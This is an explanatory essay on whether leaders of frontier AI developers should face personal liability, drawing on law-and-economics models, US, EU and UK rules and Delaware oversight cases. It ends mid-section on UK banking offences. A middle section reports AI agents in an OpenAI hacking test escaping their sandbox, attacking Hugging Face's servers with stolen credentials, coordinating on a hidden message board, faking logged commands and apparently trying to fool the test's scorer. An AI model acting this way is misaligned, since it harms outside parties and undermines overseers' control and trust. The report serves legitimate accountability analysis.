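# Personal liability of frontier AI developers' leaders, compared with executives in finance, pharmaceuticals, aviation and nuclear power

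## Why hold executives liable as well as the company?

When a company causes harm, the law usually makes the company pay. Under personal liability, a court or regulator also holds a named individual answerable, and that person can lose their own money, career or liberty. Lawmakers have written such rules for banks, drug manufacturers, airlines and nuclear plants, where one firm's failure can hurt many people who never dealt with it. The question now is whether chief executives of frontier AI developers should also answer personally for a safety failure. These developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models (several US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training). The answer depends first on what a penalty on the company fails to achieve, which is an old problem in law and economics.

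### The company and the people who run it

A company is a separate legal person that owns property, signs contracts and can be sued for harm in its own name. Its shareholders have limited liability, which means that if the company owes more than it has, they lose only what they invested. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) calls this a fundamental principle of corporate law. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay the company's creditors, but the paper describes this practice as being, like lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

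Limited liability protects people as owners and gives managers no immunity for their own actions. A manager who takes part in a wrong is liable to the victim, just as a lorry driver who runs someone over is liable even though the employer also pays. A manager who commits a crime can go to prison for it, whoever benefited. Directors and officers also owe duties to the company, chiefly to act loyally and with care. If they breach those duties, the company can sue them, or shareholders can sue on its behalf, but any damages go to the company rather than to the outsiders who were harmed.

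Companies are liable for much more than their executives are. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes the historical rule as strict vicarious liability, under which a company is liable for its employees' wrongs however careful it was. Corporate criminal liability in the United States is nearly as broad. According to a teaching text on Open Casebook, a platform for law-school materials, a company is criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. So if a chief executive took no part in the wrongdoing but ran a company in which nobody checked for it, the company is liable but the chief executive often is not. Individual accountability regimes address that gap by letting a regulator hold named executives responsible for failures in the part of the business they run.

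### Fault, sanctions and timing

An executive's legal risk depends heavily on what a prosecutor or claimant must prove. The standards range from strict liability, where having taken care is no defence, to intent. The table applies each standard to a chief executive who approved the release of an AI model that an attacker then used to cause serious damage.

| Standard | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | The chief executive's conduct |
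|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | That the harm occurred and that the law assigns it to this person | Ordered every reasonable test, and all came back clean |
| Negligence | A failure to take reasonable care | Never ordered a test that a competent executive would have ordered |
| Recklessness | Awareness of a serious and unjustified risk | Read a report warning of the danger and released the model anyway |
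| Knowledge | Practical certainty about the result | Knew that a particular customer would use the model in an attack |
| Intent | That the result was the aim | Released the model so that the attack would happen |

Civil claims mostly rest on negligence or strict liability, while serious crimes usually require recklessness or worse. This makes safety failures in large organisations hard to prosecute, because they tend to look like negligence by many people at once. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, count this diffusion of responsibility among the main reasons the law deters companies so weakly.

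A court or regulator can fine an executive, order a clawback (recovery of pay already received), or disqualify them from an industry or from senior posts. If the executive has committed a crime, a court can also send them to prison. An entity-level penalty falls only on the company. Because a company can't be imprisoned, criminal law can do little more to it than civil law can, since both end in a payment. An individual's wealth limits how much a fine can deter them, and the Open Casebook text points out that prison deters them beyond that limit.

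Liability in the ordinary sense follows harm, but a duty can also apply beforehand, such as a duty to run a test, file a report, or keep a plant shut until an inspector has signed. Breaching such a duty is punishable even if no one gets hurt, just as speeding is punishable on an empty road.

### The case for leaving discipline to the company

The best argument against personal liability is that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a strong reason to stop its staff from causing it, and better means of doing so than a prosecutor. It knows who decided what, and it can withhold a bonus, demote or dismiss without proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, makes the more general point that when company and employee can both pay and can easily bargain with each other, it matters little which of them is legally liable, because they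 can shift the cost between themselves by contract. On this view, the state's job is to set the company's penalty correctly. For instance, if half of all offenders escape punishment, the penalty should be twice the harm.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, accept that logic and show where it fails. In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee is careful, and taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000. Care is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $15,000. But the most the firm can do to punish an employee after an accident is withhold their wages. At a wage of $32,323, careful employees end up with an average of $30,000 after subtracting the cost of their effort, while careless ones end up with $31,030. Employees are therefore careless,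 even though the firm is liable for all the harm and would much prefer them to be careful.

Suppose the state adds a $100,000 fine on the employee, taken from assets the firm could never have reached. The firm has to raise the wage slightly, to $33,333, to make up for the risk. The employee then takes care, because that leaves $30,000, while carelessness leaves $28,000. The firm's expected cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the court subtracts the employee's fine from what the firm owes. Polinsky and Shavell recommend subtracting it so that the two payments together equal the harm.

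Internal discipline is enough by itself only if the company can take almost as much from the employee as the accident would cost. In one illustration from Polinsky and Shavell, a $1 million accident with a 1% probability, the employee would need $939,000 of collectible assets. They mention the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the Bhopal chemical disaster as cases in which nobody at the company, at any level, had assets close to the harm.

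They recommend holding the company strictly liable, so that its prices reflect all the damage it does, but sanctioning the employee only for negligence. An employee who meets the standard of care then avoids punishment entirely, which is a much stronger incentive to be careful than a slightly lower chance of punishment. If the threat works, the state seldom has to carry it out.

All of this assumes that the company can pay for the harm it causes. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the firm wants its employees to be careful but lacks the means to make them so. If a company could not pay for the harm it risks, its owners may instead want it to take the risk.

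### A company too poor for the harm it risks

A party is "judgment proof" when it cannot pay in full what a court awards against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party engages in too much risky activity and takes too little care while doing so. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it stands to lose only the $100 million. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the idea to AI developers, none of which could cover a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

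To illustrate the size of the problem with invented numbers, suppose a company worth $100bn can gain $3bn by releasing a model, and the release has a 1% chance of causing $1tn of harm. The chief executive owns 2% of the company. This example ignores any benefit to customers.

| | Gain from release | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $3bn | 1% of $1tn = $10bn | −$7bn |
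| The company | $3bn | 1% of $100bn = $1bn | +$2bn |
| The chief executive | $60m | 1% of $2bn = $20m | +$40m |

Everyone who decides on the release stands to gain from it, even though it is a terrible bargain for society. A larger award against the company wouldn't change this, because the company can lose at most $100bn whether a court orders it to pay $1tn or $10tn.

Shavell reviews several remedies that apply to the company rather than its executives. Compulsory insurance would stop this release, since a fair premium for full cover would be $10bn. But an insurer would have to be able to sell a $1tn policy, and if it couldn't observe how careful the company was, the policy might give the company less reason to take care than before. A minimum-assets rule keeps out careful firms as well as careless ones. Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers should pay whatever the responsible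 one cannot. Four rivals worth $100bn each would together face an expected loss of $4bn from a release that earns them nothing. That is twice what the releasing company stands to net, so they would have strong reason to press it to stop. However, the five companies together could cover only half of the harm.

### What a personal sanction would have to be worth

Threatening the chief executive personally may work no better than threatening the company if the sanction comes only after the harm. Taking the risk leaves her $40m ahead, and the harm has a 1% chance of happening. Even if a sanction were certain to follow the harm, it would have to be as bad for her as losing more than $4bn to change her choice. If she escaped it half the time, the figure would be $8bn. Her stake in the company was worth $2bn to begin with, and the same disaster would wipe it out.

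So a fine cannot deter her, and neither can most other financial penalties. Clawing back the whole $60m after the harm adds $600,000 to her expected loss. A lifetime ban that costs her $500m in future earnings adds $5m.

Unlike a fine, a prison sentence is not limited by a person's wealth. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a second-best option for cases where a person's assets, or a cap in the statute, limit what a fine can do. Many people who already have $2bn would presumably refuse another $40m if it came with a 1% chance of a long sentence, though this can't be settled by arithmetic. But an executive's real chance of prison is much lower than 1%. Admati and colleagues note that governments have often been reluctant to prosecute executives for corporate misconduct, and often unsuccessful when they tried. If one disaster in ten ended in a conviction, her chance of conviction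 would be one in a thousand.

Personal liability also has a drawback, because courts make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell warn that employees who fear a wrong verdict may take excessive precautions or turn down worthwhile projects, especially if they dislike risk.

Duties that apply before a catastrophe make punishment more likely. Suppose the law requires an independent test before release, and a regulator catches half of the executives who skip it. Punishment then no longer depends on a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening. To deter a chief executive, the sanction needs to cost them a little over $80m, and a ban from running large companies could easily cost that much.

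The same reasoning applies to the company, which weakens the case for personal liability somewhat. A company worth $100bn can pay a fine of just over $4bn for skipping the test, and that fine would also be enough to deter it. Supporters of personal sanctions therefore have to explain why the state should not just impose the fine. One answer is that states seldom impose fines that large. Admati and colleagues cite officials' worry about innocent employees and customers, and the political protection that important companies enjoy. Very harsh penalties can also backfire. Hamdani and Klement argue that in professional firms such as accountancies, the threat of destroying the firm might discourage colleagues from monitoring one another. The executive owns a fiftieth of the company, so a sanction fifty times smaller would be enough to deter her.

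Both versions depend on somebody writing the right duty. Shavell raises this problem for safety regulation in general, and Friedman thinks it is especially serious in AI, where the technology changes much faster than the rules. A required test also doesn't help if the company can pass it and still impose a risk whose cost it will never bear.

### Who ends up paying

An $80m fine deters the chief executive only if she pays it herself. Companies routinely promise to cover executives' legal costs and liabilities, which is called indemnification, and routinely buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, so that an insurer covers them. Alphabet, Google's parent, has agreed to indemnify each of its directors and executive officers to the fullest extent that Delaware law permits.

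This protects managers from frivolous lawsuits, and Polinsky and Shavell would allow it as long as the employee's and the firm's liability add up to the harm. That condition isn't met when the company cannot pay for the harm.

Admati and colleagues model what happens when misconduct stays profitable after all penalties, so that shareholders gain by cancelling their manager's incentive to avoid it. In their numerical example, the manager receives 0.4% of profits, or 0.02 in the model's units. The state then fines the manager 0.04, twice that pay, if the harmful activity goes above a threshold. Shareholders could restore the old incentive by raising the manager's share of profits to almost 9.3%, which would cost them 0.44, but promising to pay the fine costs them only 0.04. With that promise, the manager makes the same choices as before, and the personal sanction becomes a small fine on the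 company.

How far a company can protect its managers depends on the kind of liability. According to Admati and colleagues, Delaware law requires insurance to exclude deliberate crimes and knowing violations, but only once a court has established them in a final judgment that cannot be appealed, which rarely happens. Criminal liability is harder to shift to the company, which cannot serve a manager's sentence. It can still pay for the defence, or raise the manager's salary in advance to make the risk acceptable. Volkswagen paid to settle criminal charges against two of its executives.

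Under German company law, officers and directors are liable for simple negligence, with no cap on damages, and must prove that they were diligent. Wagner, in *Officers’ and Directors’ Liability Under German Law*, calls the regime a Potemkin village because comprehensive insurance and systematic under-enforcement remove most of its force.

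## What are the leaders of AI developers personally exposed to today?

The AI safety laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union let governments fine developers, but not their executives. Executives' personal risk comes almost entirely from older law, chiefly computer-crime statutes, negligence claims, rules against deceiving consumers and investors, and the duties that directors and officers owe to their company. Most of this risk depends on what an executive knew, ordered or ignored. OpenAI's published account of a July 2026 breach, which describes what its staff noticed and when, shows how hard that can be to prove.

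### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether its models could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The models ran as agents, working on long tasks by themselves, in a sandbox, a computing environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used them to attack Hugging Face itself. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on its production servers, collected more credentials and downloaded private code.

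OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents probably attacked to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

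OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards. It ran the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. But the agents also lacked the instructions and the automatic review of risky commands that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its production set-up could cut the agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. It also believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI reached both conclusions itself, with hindsight, but a claimant alleging negligence would ask why nobody had taken these precautions in June.

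The warnings had begun in May:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
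| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–21 July | Attacked more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, linked its agents to the breach and told the public |

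According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

How far up the company the warnings went matters most for personal liability. OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had connected the 27 June alert to an improvised message board more than a week earlier. OpenAI's account of these decisions names neither the responders nor the leaders. It describes regular reports to executive leadership only after the company had worked out the scope of the activity.

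METR's investigation can't settle who was at fault. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI set, and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published version.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. It has since promised to specify which teams must respond to such incidents and to clarify who has the right to pause or end a test. So OpenAI may never have clearly given one person the job of stopping the June test.

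By early October 2026, no prosecutor, regulator or claimant appears to have acted publicly against an individual over the breach. The known investigations concern companies. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. Reuters reported the same month that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the FTC began its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

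### Who pays under the AI laws

Among the state laws, only California's *SB 53* was in force when the breach happened. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since adopted very similar laws, which apply from January 2027. The table quotes the words in each law that identify who pays.

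| Law | Who pays | Maximum fine | Must an officer sign or answer personally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "A large frontier developer" | $1m per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | "a large frontier developer" | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | No, but the developer must name three contacts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "A large frontier developer" | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | No, but the developer must name three contacts and an outside auditor must sign |
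| EU AI Act | "providers of general-purpose AI models" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | No |

In the three states, a large frontier developer is one whose group earned more than $500m in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois define a "person" broadly enough to include an individual, so in theory a very rich individual who trained a frontier model alone could owe the fine, but a chief executive whose company trained the model would not.

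The state fines are also small: $1m is 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. The company in the previous section's invented example would need to face a fine of more than $4bn. Lawmakers in both states had considered larger fines. New York's original maximums were $10m and $30m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California lawmakers cut theirs from $10m to $1m while SB 53 was going through the legislature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

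The July breach may not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, such as more than $1bn of damage. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had successfully faked some of the commands recorded in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which looks like deception. But SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could argue that the deception happened in an evaluation, ExploitGym, and California could reply that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. If California won, and OpenAI hadn't reported the incident within 15 days of discovering it, the state could fine the company. Such reports are exempt from public-records requests,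 so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring developers to name the people responsible for their conduct. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a statement listing its major owners and three contacts, and Illinois requires the same. The contacts receive official inquiries but are not responsible for the company's conduct. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" caused the harm.

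New York could still add a personal duty. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That department's cybersecurity rules already require a bank's highest-ranking executive to sign a yearly statement about compliance. No one has tested whether the new office could demand the same signature from an AI developer.

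Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits begin in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), the auditor must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for its controls. This encourages companies to put someone in charge of those controls, but that person faces no penalty.

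Another Illinois rule could matter more to executives. A large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Those who receive a report will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about the danger. An officer accused in a report doesn't receive it.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for intentional or negligent breaches. A developer with €40bn of turnover could be fined €1.2bn. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also commits signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation, up to the management body. That commitment applies to the company, and Article 101 still gives the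 Commission no power to fine the managers who are assigned responsibility.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. No one can be fined under it, and the signatures create no personal liability by themselves. The FTC might treat it as deception if a company told customers it was following the accord while ignoring it.

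### Computer crime and negligence

When a person breaks into a company's servers, the obvious charge in the United States is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act requires the person to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, though in some cases they need not have intended the resulting damage. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, and nothing in its account suggests that an employee told them to attack Hugging Face.

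Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who told staff to keep alerts like the June one out of writing might meet both conditions, while an executive who never heard about the June alert meets neither.

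Executives would find it harder to explain the next breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page post-mortem, and any executive who has read it knows that a group of agents can escape a sandbox and attack strangers. An executive who then approved a similar test with the same weaknesses could look reckless. Recklessness doesn't satisfy a statute that requires intentional access, but it could matter a great deal if somebody died, because manslaughter doesn't require intent to kill.

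Negligence is easier to prove than intent, but a claimant must still show that the executive took part in the wrong. The leading California case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A condominium resident installed outdoor lights after a burglary, and the board ordered her to disconnect them. An intruder then attacked her in the dark. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally, because they had allegedly known of the danger and made it worse.

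Under that ruling, a director can be liable for authorising the harmful conduct, or for failing to act on a hazard under their control that they knew or should have known about. A claimant against an AI executive would want evidence that the executive approved the test, or had heard about the earlier escapes and let the test resume. According to OpenAI, the people with the clearest warnings in June were on-call staff, who are poor targets for a large claim. California courts are more reluctant to hold officers personally liable for purely financial losses than for injuries, and the losses from a hacked server are mostly financial.

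### Deceiving customers and investors

The FTC can pursue individuals as well as companies for unfair or deceptive practices. To get an order against an executive, it generally has to show that the executive took part in the practice or had authority to control it. Before making the executive pay, courts usually also require proof that he or she knew of the deception or was recklessly indifferent to it.

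The FTC used this power in a case about poor security at Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company whose data breach exposed information about 2.5 million people. The FTC alleged that Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about security problems two years before the breach and failed to fix them. Rellas paid no fine, but the FTC's 2023 order binds him personally. If he takes a senior role at any other business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he has to make sure that it has a security programme.

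That precedent would fit an AI developer fairly well if its chief executive had ignored known weaknesses that exposed customers' data. It fits the Hugging Face breach less well, since OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Under Rule 10b-5, the general US rule against securities fraud, executives can be personally liable if they mislead investors about a material safety problem knowingly or recklessly, but not if they are merely negligent. The rule applies even if the company is private.

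A public share offering lowers that standard. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign the registration statement, which contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, if the statement is materially misleading, investors can sue everyone who signed it without proving intent. Individual signers avoid liability if they can show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing the statement was accurate. Section 11 will apply to leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic only once their company registers shares for public sale. OpenAI was planning a listing but had not yet registered shares when *The Business Times* reported on its revenue in August 2026. The chief executive of a listed company must also certify its financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

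These securities rules protect investors who lose money. A developer that candidly warned investors that its agents might attack strangers would have a good defence to a securities claim after an attack, even though the warning would not have made the strangers any safer.

### The duty to monitor under Delaware law

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Their directors and officers must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, an oversight duty that Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in *Caremark* (1996). In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they either utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or set one up and then consciously ignore the information it produces.

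Both are forms of bad faith, so directors who honestly tried to set up a safety system have not breached their duty, even if the system is badly designed. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. The claim also belongs to the company, so a shareholder suing on its behalf must usually show, before getting full access to evidence, that the board is too compromised to decide whether to sue.

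In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit over a board's failure to monitor safety proceed. Blue Bell, an ice-cream manufacturer, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The plaintiff used company records to argue that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for bringing warnings to directors. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and the court held that its board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether the ice cream was safe to eat.

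The Boeing case, one of the most successful oversight cases, followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors proceed, and they settled for $237.5m. The directors paid none of this themselves. Their insurers paid it, and the money went to Boeing, less the shareholders' legal costs. The families of the dead received nothing from the settlement and had to bring separate claims.

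Both cases concerned boards, but in *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers also have an oversight duty, usually limited to their own part of the business. An officer who learns of a serious problem there must deal with it or report it upward. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment, and the court later dismissed the case. The principle would also apply to a head of security or safety research at an AI developer.

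A shareholder claim over the Hugging Face breach would be hard to win. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the OpenAI Foundation has a board-level Safety and Security Committee, so it would be hard to argue that nobody had tried to create a reporting system. When responders discovered the compromise on 5 July, they took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Their response was inadequate but not obviously in bad faith. The shareholder's best argument would concern the early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If internal records showed that a senior officer had understood those warnings and chosen to do nothing, the *McDonald's* ruling would apply. If the warnings never reached a senior officer, it probably wouldn't. A company therefore benefits from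 poor internal communication, as long as it has some reporting system.

A private company's shareholders are mostly founders, staff and investors who want its value to rise, and they have little reason to bring such a case. Hugging Face could not bring one unless it owned shares in OpenAI.

### Britain's offences for online-service managers

The United Kingdom already has criminal offences for managers of technology companies, though for a different kind of failure. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can demand information from an online service and require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company fails to comply with the demand, that manager also commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

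A company also commits a crime if it disobeys certain Ofcom decisions about protecting children. An officer who consented to the offence, connived at it or caused it by neglect is guilty too, and can go to prison for up to two years. Even if a child sees something harmful, a manager risks prison only after Ofcom has investigated and ordered the company to act, and the company has disobeyed. By then, a senior manager can't easily claim that nobody told them.

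The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, would let the police order an online platform to remove illegal knife adverts within 48 hours. A platform that failed to comply could owe £60,000, and the executive it had named as responsible could owe up to £10,000 personally.

The Online Safety Act regulates content, mainly on search engines, pornography sites and services where users share material, so it applies to some chatbots but not to the testing of an unreleased model. An AI company could break into another firm's servers during an internal test without any manager committing an offence under the act.

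## How does UK financial regulation tie each failure to a named manager?

UK banks cannot appoint a chief executive, a finance chief or a head of risk until a regulator has approved the person, and each of them must have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank then breaks the rules in one of those areas, the regulator knows from the start of its investigation which manager was responsible for that area. These requirements come from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most UK financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, enforces it together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

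The regulator can find a named manager at fault only if it proves that the manager did less than they reasonably should have. In ten years, it has rarely done so against anyone senior at a large bank.

### Why Parliament wanted names

UK regulators vetted senior bankers under the Approved Persons Regime long before the 2008 financial crisis, but the regime did little to hold them accountable afterwards. HBOS needed a taxpayer rescue, yet the regulator at the time fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. In 2012 the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to regulators' decisions, overturned a £100,000 fine on John Pottage, who had run the UK wealth-management business of the Swiss bank UBS. The business had serious control failures, but the regulator couldn't show that Pottage had responded to them unreasonably.

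Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in the same year, after it emerged that bank staff had rigged the LIBOR interest rate. The Commission concluded that senior bankers had very little personal accountability. According to a summary by the FCA (2013), they "claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decision-making" when things went wrong. Jones Day's *Personal responsibility of directors and senior managers of banks* (2013) adds that complex decision-making and extensive delegation had led the regulator to put cases against senior individuals in the "too difficult" box.

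The first theme of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) was to make individual responsibility a reality, "especially at the most senior levels". The report proposed that banks assign their most important responsibilities to specific people in advance. The Bank of England's *Response to Final Report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* accepted this and said the Prudential Regulation Authority would require banks to assign key activities and risks to individuals, including the chief executive. Parliament enacted most of the scheme in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013.

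### How a bank puts a manager in charge

Suppose a bank wants to hire a chief operations officer, whose job includes running its computer systems. The bank first checks that the candidate is "fit and proper" (honest, competent and financially sound) and obtains references and a criminal-record check. It then applies to the regulators, who have three months to decide. The FCA (2026) reported deciding 94.7% of recent applications within two months.

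The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what this person will manage. The bank must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how all the senior managers' statements fit together and who reports to whom. A regulator can use the map to spot any part of the bank that nobody runs, or where two managers could each later claim the other was in charge.

Banks might still leave unpopular jobs unassigned, so the regulators publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities" and require each firm to assign each one to a senior manager. The list includes preventing financial crime and protecting clients' assets.

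Once in post, the operations chief must follow conduct rules. Some apply to almost everyone at the bank, such as acting with integrity, using due skill and care, and being open with regulators. Senior managers have four more. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively, to ensure it complies with regulation, and to delegate only to suitable people whom they then oversee. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

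Some staff below the senior managers, such as traders and financial advisers, could still do significant harm. The firm must certify every year that each of them is fit and proper, but no regulator approves them. According to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), certification covers about 139,000 people.

A regulator can fine a manager who breaks these rules, censure them publicly or ban them from the industry. FCA rules forbid firms from paying fines the FCA imposes on their managers. They also forbid insurance against these fines, although insurance can still cover legal costs. A firm therefore cannot promise to pay these fines, as it does in Admati and colleagues' model, but it can still pay a manager a higher salary in advance.

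### What the regulator has to prove

The duty of responsibility is in sections 66A and 66B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To penalise someone under it, the regulator has to establish four things:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the relevant time.
2. The firm was breaking a regulatory requirement at that time.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred.
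4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or to stop it continuing.

The statement of responsibilities and the map are mainly evidence for the third point. They aren't conclusive, because the FCA also looks at how the firm worked in practice, using evidence such as minutes and emails. An executive who actually ran a department can still be liable even if the paperwork named someone else.

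Because of the second point, managers cannot be liable under the duty if the firm broke no rule, no matter how careless they were or how terrible the outcome was.

Most disputes are about the fourth point, a negligence standard. Under its guidance, the FCA compares the manager with a competent person in the same job at the same time, without hindsight. It considers what the manager knew or should have known, and whether they looked into warning signs or accepted a weak explanation. A manager who delegated a task must have had good reason to trust the person who took it on, and must have kept checking. The FCA makes some allowance for what a new manager inherited, but expects them to have asked about it.

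Under the 2013 act as originally passed, once the regulator had proved the first three points, the manager was liable unless they could disprove the fourth by showing that they had taken reasonable steps. CMS's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) criticised this as unfair, asking why an individual should have to prove innocence when the regulator couldn't prove guilt, and why any competent person would accept a senior post in a UK bank on those terms.

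The Treasury abandoned the reversed burden of proof in October 2015, when it decided to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other firms. It argued that the burden would be disproportionate for small firms, and Parliament replaced it in 2016. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, called this a change of process rather than substance.

He was right that the standard of behaviour stayed the same. But the burden of proof decides the case when evidence is missing. If nobody kept a record of the meeting at which a manager heard about a danger, the missing record would have counted against the manager under the 2013 version, but now counts against the regulator.

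### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The Commission also wanted a criminal offence for senior bankers who carried out their responsibilities recklessly. Parliament created a narrower one in section 36 of the 2013 act, with a maximum sentence of seven years. It applies to a senior manager who takes or agrees to a decision about how the bank does business, or who fails to take steps that could have prevented it. The manager must have known that carrying out the decision might cause the bank to fail. Their conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and the decision must have caused the failure.

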